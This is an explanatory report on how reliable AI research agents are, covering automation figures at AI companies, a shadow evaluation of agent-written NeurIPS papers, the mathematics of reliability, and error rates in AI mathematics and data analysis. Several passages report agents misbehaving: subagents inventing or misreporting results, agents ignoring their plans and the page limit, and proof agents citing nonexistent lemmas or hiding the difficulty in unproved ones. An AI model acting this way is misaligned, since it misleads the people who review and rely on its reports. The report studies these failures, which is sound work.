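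OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the key ideas behind its recent models. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, researchers working on safety and the later stages of training attributed all the main ideas to people. Some working on pretraining, the first and largest stage, said they had developed certain solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

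Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by the time they would take people, and it relies partly on ratings that Claude generated. The 26% is a share of all the company's research work, including work that people never delegated, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks.

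METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic in November. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also does not show whether the gains extend to research with less clear goals.

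Anthropic's automated alignment researchers show what agents can do when the goal is clear. Several agents worked in parallel on ways to train a stronger model using supervision from a weaker one, a stand-in for the AI safety problem of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents' score for each attempt was the performance of the resulting model, so they didn't have to decide what would count as an answer. They did better than human researchers in a limited comparison.

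### A test on unpublished research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on research that has no such score, using what it calls shadow evaluations. The researchers gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not have found the answer online or learned it in training, and the graders had already spent months on the question. Blind peer review would have been a weaker test. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones.

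Kirgis and colleagues took one research question from each of two submissions to NeurIPS 2026, and did not hint at which approaches were promising. One submission was about the personas that language models can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model has learned from, for a type of model that makes predictions from tables.

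Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credits, credits for graphics processors (GPUs), a virtual computer and web access. Each could start subagents, including one that reviewed the finished draft, and could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened three times: to fix a bug in the scaffold, to add a sixth day to the original five, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

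The agents managed the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed GPU machines and assembled complete papers. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers who wrote the original papers were impressed by the literature reviews, and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The personas agent also found that training a model narrowly on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, a minor result that its reviewer thought potentially interesting.

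But the authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the first, found the choice of experiments bizarre and the writing so hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected to its central inference. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

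The team then spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs and identified five kinds of failure, according to their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology).

The first was poor judgement about what makes research publishable. The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Their review subagent noticed many of these problems but usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the human experts rejected outright.

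The second was a lack of creativity when something went wrong. Across fifteen rounds of review, the subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to run a better experiment or reframe the question. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

Third, the agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither agent changed its overall direction after the first day. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that what it had been asked to find did not exist.

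Fourth, they managed their resources badly. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents stopped following instructions as the runs went on. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

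Kirgis and colleagues did not find dishonesty among the causes. The agents showed no sign of having hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more attractive. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each error, as its instructions required.

The team repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, in case the first model or its scaffold was to blame. This agent found and used a real-world dataset, a significant improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its chosen solution properly or write it up. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper made no novel contribution.

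### How far to trust the result

Two papers are a very small sample, and both were about AI. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which could have made them less receptive to a different approach. They were also coauthors of the study, and some of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have released the reviews. Such biases could easily lead reviewers to reject a borderline paper, but they are less likely to explain scores of 1 and 2, especially since the AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms.

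The agents also had less time and computing power than the original authors, who had worked for months. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more would have helped, because the agents didn't use what they had. The bug in OpenClaw may also have contributed, since the agent lost some of its context at each restart, but the run with five restarts had the same problems as the run with 14.

The models are a more serious limitation. The team could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research, and stronger models have appeared since. The results are good evidence about two agents from mid-2026, but they don't establish what agents can do now. OpenAI's November report gives some reason to think the weakness has persisted. According to The Rundown AI, the staff interviewed for it, who have access to newer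 models, still criticised the agents' research judgement.

### Why good engineering can produce bad research

An agent gets faster and clearer feedback in engineering than in research. When a GPU machine crashes, the agent gets an error message, tries a repair and soon sees whether it worked. It can easily repeat this dozens of times. No error message appears when a dataset is too narrow or a question is no longer interesting. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations did raise problems of this kind, but they mixed them with many minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight.

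Small errors of judgement can also add up even when all the code works. The agents tested their most ambitious hypothesis first, using a little data, and dropped it if they saw no effect. If such a test has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that abandons each idea after one failed test will discard 70% of its correct ideas, starting with the most ambitious, and can end up with its least interesting hypothesis.

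The same division appears in scientific software. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which research groups used coding agents to repair or rebuild their tools. One project rewrote STAR, a widely used program that finds where fragments of genetic sequence belong in a genome. The team could use the original program to verify the new one, and on a test with yeast data the two agreed in more than 99.8% of cases. Across the projects, agents completed well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, so researchers shifted much of their effort from writing code to checking it.

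Agents could still take over a good deal of research if much of it can be turned into tasks with a score. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving scores on known measures. AI companies have many such measures, and Anthropic's alignment researchers made progress on one of them. Most other sciences have fewer, and a biologist may need weeks of laboratory work to get one score.

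Developers might also build a verifier for research itself. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good papers from bad ones, developers could use its verdicts to train agents, much as they already use software tests. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft of two bad papers. But a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same, so someone would also have to test it on good papers.

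## How reliable must a system be before a stage can be handed over?

The success rate a system needs before it can take over a stage of research depends on how many steps build on one another, how many errors the checks catch, how much time and money checking takes, how much harm a missed error does, and how plausible the system's ideas are before anyone tests them. A system that writes mathematical proofs can be useful even if it fails 99 times out of 100, because a proof checker rejects the failures with little effort, but a system that recommends drug doses has to be right almost every time. Simple calculations show roughly how much each factor matters. Their inputs are illustrative except where a source supplies them.

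### Errors across a chain of steps

Suppose a stage has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.95^20, or 36%. To get the whole stage right 90% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

Checking each step is another way to reach 90%. Let p be the probability that a step is right and d the share of wrong steps that the check catches. The agent repeats any step that fails the check. An attempt is wrong and passes anyway with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), so the probability that an accepted step is right is:

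p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

With p at 0.95 and d at 0.9, this comes to 99.5%, and a chain of 20 accepted steps is right about 90% of the time. The agent needs only about 21 attempts on average to complete the 20 steps.

This assumes that the check never rejects a correct step. If it rejects one in five of them, the chain is still right 88% of the time, but the agent needs about 26 attempts. The extra attempts matter little when each takes a few minutes of computing, but a lot when each takes a week of growing cells.

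The assumption that errors are independent is more important. Suppose instead that the agent always gets 95% of steps right and always gets the other 5% wrong, perhaps because it lacks some knowledge. Retrying can't fix those steps. Each wrong attempt has a one in ten chance of passing the check, so if the agent keeps trying, a wrong answer eventually gets through. The chain is then right only 36% of the time, the same as with no check. But if the agent had to ask a person for help after two failed attempts, 81% of these errors would reach the person.

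Real agents fall between these two cases. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 software tasks. They found that the agent succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, according to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. So when an agent fails a task, a second attempt is less likely to succeed than its average success rate suggests.

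An older test, cited in *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), gave a similar result. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of simulated customer-service tasks on a single attempt, but only 25% on all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have completed only about 2% of them all eight times. The model could evidently do some tasks reliably, but far fewer than its single-attempt score suggested. Khanal and colleagues add that errors also cluster within a run, because a confused agent tends to stay confused.

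### Longer tasks

Few research tasks come with a list of steps, so it is often easier to work with a task's length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard, the rate at which failures occur at a given point among the runs that have not failed yet. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent's hazard is roughly constant for each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and this half-life is the 50% time horizon that METR measures. The probability of completing a task of length t is:

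S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T50)

Here T50 is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The horizon for any other success rate q is T50 × ln(q)/ln(0.5), where T50 is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, the 99% horizon about a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. Ord's model fitted METR's early data reasonably well. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a ratio of about a quarter, compared with the third that the model predicts. Ord thought the fit was indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

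In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve, and k controls how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and the estimate for people was 0.37.

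If the hazard falls as a task goes on, agents with a given 50% horizon should succeed more often than Ord first predicted on tasks longer than that horizon, but less often on shorter tasks. The shorter tasks are the ones a laboratory would hand over if it needed high reliability. The table applies three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
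|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 14 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve, with β = 1 | 4 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 minutes |
| Weibull curve, with k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 50 seconds |

The curves differ most at a 99% success rate, where METR has the least data. Ord reports that the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the fitted logistic curve does. The logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull somewhat more plausible before considering the fit. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

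### Does an agent become safer as it goes on?

In a November 2026 preprint, Zhao argues that horizon curves can't answer this question because they compare different tasks, and tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard in each. The combined hazard starts at 0.37 per hour. By the four-hour mark, the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so most of the tasks it hasn't yet failed are easy, and the combined hazard is only 0.09 per hour. The hazard appears to have fallen by three-quarters, although it didn't fall within any task.

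Zhao proves that no logistic or Weibull curve, however precisely METR measured it, could rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help detect one. Under a constant hazard, running a one-hour task twice exposes the agent to two hours of risk, so it should succeed on both runs about as often as on a single run of a two-hour task with the same mix of difficulty. If it succeeds on both more often than that, the hazard is rising.

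Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. In the older of two datasets, comparing runs from separate batches suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer dataset, it did so for three of the five leading models that could be compared this way. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared for all ten leading models. These findings also depend on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, such as that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. Zhao, the sole author, used AI assistants for much of the mathematics, code and writing, and reports personally checking the proofs and results. The paper's negative argument is stronger because it follows from long-established results in survival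 statistics.

Other evidence on the direction of the hazard is mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the hazard accelerates in agents that make business decisions, and advises operators to plan for shorter tasks than a constant rate would allow. The effect of task length also depends on the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-source models on 396 tasks, giving partial credit for unfinished work. The average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but barely changed on document processing, from 0.74 to 0.71. Zhao suggests settling the question by observing agents on the same task at several lengths.

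### Forecasts of high reliability

This uncertainty greatly affects forecasts. Ord originally calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon, assuming that horizons double every seven months. With the more recent doubling time of about four months, the delay would be about two years under a constant hazard, but nearly three and a half years under a Weibull curve with k at 0.6. Both figures assume that the curve keeps its shape as models improve. Ord notes that k has changed little so far, but nobody has measured 99% horizons well enough to confirm the forecast.

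Even at lower reliability thresholds, the horizon estimates are uncertain. In January 2026, METR said its 50% horizons could be off by about a factor of two in either direction, and by more for the newest models. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to use a computer visually. The statistician Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. Zhao explains that the figure changes by that much depending on whether it describes a task of typical difficulty or an average over easy and hard tasks.

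Nguyen and Fithian found another problem with extrapolating to short tasks. In METR's suite, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. If a laboratory split a half-hour task into pieces of a few minutes, the AI might therefore be only slightly more reliable on each piece, and every piece would have to succeed.

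A laboratory that needs 99% reliability would do better to test for it directly. If an agent completed 299 independent, representative tasks without a failure, the laboratory could be 95% confident that its success rate was at least 99%. For a rate of 80%, 14 successes in a row would be enough. A laboratory can easily collect 299 cases if the task is reading measurements from images, but a typical laboratory will never run 299 comparable drug-discovery projects.

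### What an error costs

A system that often fails may still be worth using if its failures are cheap. Suppose a person would charge H to do a stage of research. An agent attempts it for g, and checking the finished result costs v and catches a share d of wrong results. Whenever the agent is wrong, a person eventually has to do the work after all. An error that passes the check also causes a further loss L before anyone discovers it. If the agent is right with probability p, the expected cost of using it is:

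g + v + (1 − p)H + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

Handover pays when this is less than H, which happens when:

p > (g + v + (1 − d)L) / (H + (1 − d)L)

Suppose a stage costs $4,000 when a person does it, while an agent's attempt costs $200 and checking it costs $600. If missed errors do no further harm, the agent breaks even at a success rate of 800/4,000, or 20%. If a missed error costs $20,000 and the check catches 90% of errors, the break-even rate is 2,800/6,000, or 47%. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks without intervention. At that rate, an agent would save money in the first case and lose it in the second.

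| Loss from a missed error | Share of errors caught | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 20% |
| $20,000 | 99% | 24% |
| $20,000 | 90% | 47% |
| $20,000 | 50% | 77% |
| $1 million | 90% | 97% |

In this example, better checking helps much more than a cheaper agent. Making the agent free would lower the break-even success rate only from 47% to 43%, while catching 99% of errors instead of 90% would lower it to 24%. No success rate is high enough if running the agent and checking its output cost more than having a person do the work.

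Deciding when to stop checking is a separate calculation. A check costs v and saves (1 − p)dL on average, where p is the agent's success rate, d is the share of errors the check catches, and L is the loss from an uncaught error. Dropping the check makes sense only when p exceeds 1 − v/(dL). If a check costs $600 and catches 90% of errors, that threshold is 96.7% for a $20,000 loss and 99.93% for a $1 million loss. An agent with a 60% success rate can be well worth using and still be far too unreliable to work without review.

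The formula leaves out human error, which biases the comparison against the agent. If the person also makes a $20,000 error in 5% of cases, the expected cost of the human route rises by $1,000, and the agent's break-even rate drops from 47% to 40%. L is the hardest quantity to estimate. A wrong result in a published paper can lead other groups to waste years of work. Those groups bear the loss, not the laboratory that saved $3,200 by using an agent, so a laboratory that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too low.

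### Many cheap hypotheses

AI systems can generate hypotheses at very little cost, and a bad idea does no harm if someone discards it. But hypothesis generation still requires some reliability, because when a laboratory tests many implausible ideas, chance alone will make some of them look right.

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Their experiments have 80% power, meaning that they detect 80% of real effects, and they wrongly report an effect for 5% of the false hypotheses. They will find 80 of the 100 true ones and get 45 false positives from the other 900. About 64% of their positive findings are true. If only 1% of the hypotheses are true, they find eight true effects among roughly 58 positive results, so only 14% of the findings are true. The experiments are equally good in both cases. The general formula, with prior plausibility π, power w and false-positive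 rate α, is:

Share of positive findings that are true = πw / (πw + (1 − π)α)

This is the earlier formula for an accepted step, rewritten to allow for correct steps that the check rejects. A hypothesis is a step that is right with probability π, and the experiment is a check that catches 95% of wrong ones. Such a check can make a fairly reliable chain very reliable, but it isn't nearly enough to make a long list of guesses reliable.

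Whether an AI hypothesis generator helps therefore depends on how it changes π. If it lets a laboratory test ten times as many ideas but each is a tenth as likely to be true, the laboratory makes no more discoveries and gets more than ten times as many false positives. If the ideas are as plausible as those of human experts, having more of them helps, as long as the laboratory can afford to test them.

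Laboratories can compensate with stricter tests. If they independently repeat every positive experiment and keep only the results that replicate, the share of findings that are true in the 1% case rises from 14% to 72%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 89%, but keeping the power at 80% would then require larger experiments. Ding and colleagues describe a system called Popper that automates part of this work. It runs a sequence of attempts to falsify each hypothesis and controls the share of false discoveries across the whole set.

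These safeguards fail if the agent can choose its analysis after it has the data. An agent that tries ten independent analyses of a false hypothesis and reports the best one has a 40% chance of finding a "significant" result at the 5% level. If 10% of the hypotheses it tests are true, only about 22% of its positive findings would be true, even if it never missed a real effect. In practice the analyses would usually overlap, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The person or software that evaluates the finding needs to know how many analyses the agent tried.

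### What different verifiers can catch

In each of these calculations, a better verifier lowers the required success rate. Ding and colleagues rank verifiers on an eight-level ladder by two criteria: whether passing the check means that the claim is true, and how hard it is for a system to pass without being right. Proof checkers are at the top, followed by executable tests and physical measurements, then checks of cited sources. Human experts are further down, and a model's assessment of its own work is at the bottom. The threshold for handover also depends on how much each verdict costs and how long it takes. The table accounts for both, so the clinical trial is last even though a good trial is much stronger evidence than an expert's opinion.

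| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong | Success rate the system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof is valid | The formal statement may not match the intended claim | Very low, because failed attempts cost only computing time |
| Test suite | The code works on the tested inputs | Untested inputs, or a right answer from a wrong method | Low if the tests cover what matters |
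| Physical measurement | The sample has the measured property | The explanation, and anything the instruments don't measure | Moderate, because each failure uses up samples and instrument time |
| Check against sources | The cited evidence exists and is relevant | Whether the evidence as a whole supports the conclusion | Fairly high if people will act on the conclusion |
| Expert judgement | A specialist found no serious fault | Plausible errors, and anything the expert didn't see | High, because reviews are slow and miss errors |
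| Clinical trial | The treatment worked in the patients studied | Rare harms, and effects in other patients | At least as high as for candidates that people choose |

Clinical trials are too slow and expensive to filter an agent's guesses. The sponsor pays for the trial whoever proposed the drug, so an AI system that selects candidates needs to match the success rate of human selection. It doesn't have to be right most of the time, because human selectors aren't either. Checks are weaker before the trial. Ding and colleagues note that an agent can cite a real shadow on a chest X-ray and still reach the wrong diagnosis, and that checking its evidence would confirm only that the shadow exists. An agent's prediction of a trial's outcome can't be checked until someone runs the trial.

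One project often needs several of these verifiers. In a self-driving laboratory, an instrument can confirm that a new material conducts electricity well, but it can't confirm the agent's explanation of why. Ding and colleagues warn that a strong check on one claim can make other claims in the same report seem better supported than they are. A laboratory could reasonably let an agent choose and measure samples on its own but have a scientist review every claim about mechanism.

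A system's confidence in its own output is useful but not an independent check. A high confidence score, such as one from AlphaFold, means that similar outputs were usually right, but the output in question can still be wrong.

Human review also catches fewer errors than its cost might suggest. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, because the bugs were in internal logic that the reviewers couldn't see. Its work improved once the feedback drew on the code. So d for a human check depends on what the reviewer can inspect, and a scientist who reads only a finished report may catch few of the errors made during the analysis.

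### Consistency, calibration and severity

The calculations above use an average success rate, but two agents with the same average can need very different supervision. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, drawing on safety-critical fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

Consistency is whether an agent gets the same outcome when it repeats a task. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency r, its consistency score for that task is (2r − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents that each succeed 90% of the time overall can have different scores. One that always fails on the same tenth of tasks and succeeds on the rest scores 1, while one with a 90% chance on every task scores 0.64. Once a laboratory has learned which tasks the first agent fails,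 it can give those to people. It can't count on the second agent for any particular task, but it can run that agent several times and compare the answers, which wouldn't help with the first agent because its outcomes don't change.

A system is robust if it still performs well when conditions change, for example when a tool fails, a database returns its columns in a new order, or a user words the same request differently. This matters in research because instruments, file formats and software change during a project.

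Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence helps to identify its failures. It depends on calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. An agent discriminates well if it states higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and states 90% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all. If an agent discriminates well, scientists could catch most of its errors by checking only the tenth of results with the lowest stated confidence.

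The fourth part is safety, which Rabanser and colleagues define as how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results. They leave it out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. The same problem affects L in the break-even formula. If 99 missed errors cost $1,000 each and one costs $1 million, the average loss is about $11,000, and over 90% of it comes from the severe error. In that case, a check for the severe kind of error is worth more than a check that catches most of the others.

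Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Accuracy rose quickly over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Calibration improved noticeably and the newest models broke fewer rules, but consistency stayed low. Discrimination improved on simulated customer-service tasks but not on general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. The models handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to a simple rewording of the instructions. The tests used only 165 assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with one scaffold for each set, and none of the tasks was a stage of scientific research.

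They recommend requiring more reliability from agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant for someone who reviews its output, but they consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system. Safety-critical industries also set stricter limits for worse failures. US aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A laboratory could likewise accept frequent failed syntheses from an agent but almost no overwriting of original data.

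## How often are AI research systems right today?

AI research systems are most dependable where a strong verifier checks their output. In mathematics they fail on most of the open problems they try, but a proof that passes a proof checker is almost certainly valid. AI-written reports on data and published papers have no such check, and in one well-known test about a fifth of their statements were wrong. Agents that attempt whole machine-learning papers usually fail to produce one that experts would accept. These results come from different tasks and several generations of models, so they indicate where errors occur better than they indicate any current system's error rate.

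### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof as code in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every logical step. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested how many open problems an AI system could settle this way. Their system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a Lean file that states a theorem and has a placeholder for the proof. Agents built on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro write part of a proof, run the compiler and use its error messages to revise. They can pass smaller goals to AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover. A cheaper model ranks the unfinished attempts to help decide which ones the agents develop further. The system succeeds only when no placeholder remains.

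The team ran it on every open problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators that had a Lean version at the time, 353 in all. It solved nine, or 2.5%, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, or 9%. At these rates it would probably fail on any particular problem someone needed solved, but no mathematician had to read the failed attempts to rule them out.

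The rejected attempts show why the compiler is needed. In a sample of failures, the agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma (an intermediate result) that restated the original problem in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. In other cases it relied on lemmas that it described as established results but that did not exist.

Without a formal check, people have to find such faults. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for turning written proofs into Lean, cites an earlier DeepMind attempt on the Erdős problems. Of 200 candidate solutions that DeepMind marked as correct or incorrect, 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". That success rate was close to AlphaProof Nexus's on the integer sequences, but here somebody had to separate the 13 meaningfully correct solutions from the other 187.

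Lean also can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians wanted. Two Erdős problems originally referred to the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several technical meanings. AlphaProof Nexus proved both under one meaning, then proved corrected versions after the team realised the wording was ambiguous. It also first solved a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list for real-valued functions, and Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts compare each Erdős statement with the original conjecture, so their nine solutions still depended on some human checking.

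Even when an AI system's proof is valid, the result may not be new. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, which another AI system formalised in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one of them, number 397, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager had made a worse mistake of this kind, announcing that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems when it had only found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that lists the problems, had marked them as open only because he didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

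### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and a claimed answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. Some of the results have Lean proofs. The others have arguments in ordinary mathematical prose that a reader has to check.

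About 42% of the main results in the 700 AI mathematical works OpenAI published had computer-checkable proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), a Spanish-language news report from late November. OpenAI had used a stricter standard two months earlier in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced results from an internal version of its Astra model and included a Lean certificate for each one.

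Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), OpenAI revised 14 more to fix problems ranging from faulty proofs to an outdated citation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts. The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this counts only problems found in one day, so the true share is probably higher.

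Mathematicians' opinions of the rest vary. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and considered seven of them relevant. Only one had a formal proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A proof like that may be correct, but other mathematicians can't easily confirm it or learn from it.

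These reactions don't establish an error rate. To estimate one, reviewers would have to check a random sample of the unformalised manuscripts, and their estimate would cover only what OpenAI chose to publish. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel has not endorsed the findings.

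### Data analysis and literature

The best-known figures for work without a formal verifier come from Kosmos, a research agent made by the company Edison Scientific. A user supplies a dataset and a research goal. In a run of up to about 12 hours, Kosmos alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature, then writes a report that links each statement to the code or paper it is based on. A run cost $200 when Kosmos launched in late 2025.

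For the developers' 2025 paper on the system, scientists checked 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements about data analysis and 82.1% for those about the literature, but 57.9% for statements that combined the two into an interpretation. The sample is small, particularly for interpretation, and the developers organised the evaluation. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a reader can rerun an analysis or look up a paper but can't check an interpretation as directly.

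A conclusion usually depends on more than one statement. One that needs a statement of each kind will be right about 41% of the time (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579) if the errors are independent. The links to code and papers therefore matter a great deal, because they let a scientist check the statements behind an important conclusion.

The evidence for OpenScientist, a research agent described in *Nature Medicine* in November 2026, consists of five case studies. They can show what kinds of work the system can do, but they are too few to estimate how often it is wrong.

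Benchmarks have larger samples. AstaBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, has more than 2,400 problems in literature search, coding, data analysis and complete research projects. The best agent in the original tests scored just over 50% overall. That score is out of date because the agents used 2025 models, but the tests also showed that skill at one stage of research didn't guarantee skill at the others.

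A benchmark can also overstate how well agents analyse data. In BAISBench, a test of biological discovery, agents answer 193 questions about measurements from single cells. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) finds that a reference statistic could decide only 22 of these questions from the data supplied. On the others, an agent might answer correctly by remembering biology from its training, which wouldn't help it discover something not yet known.

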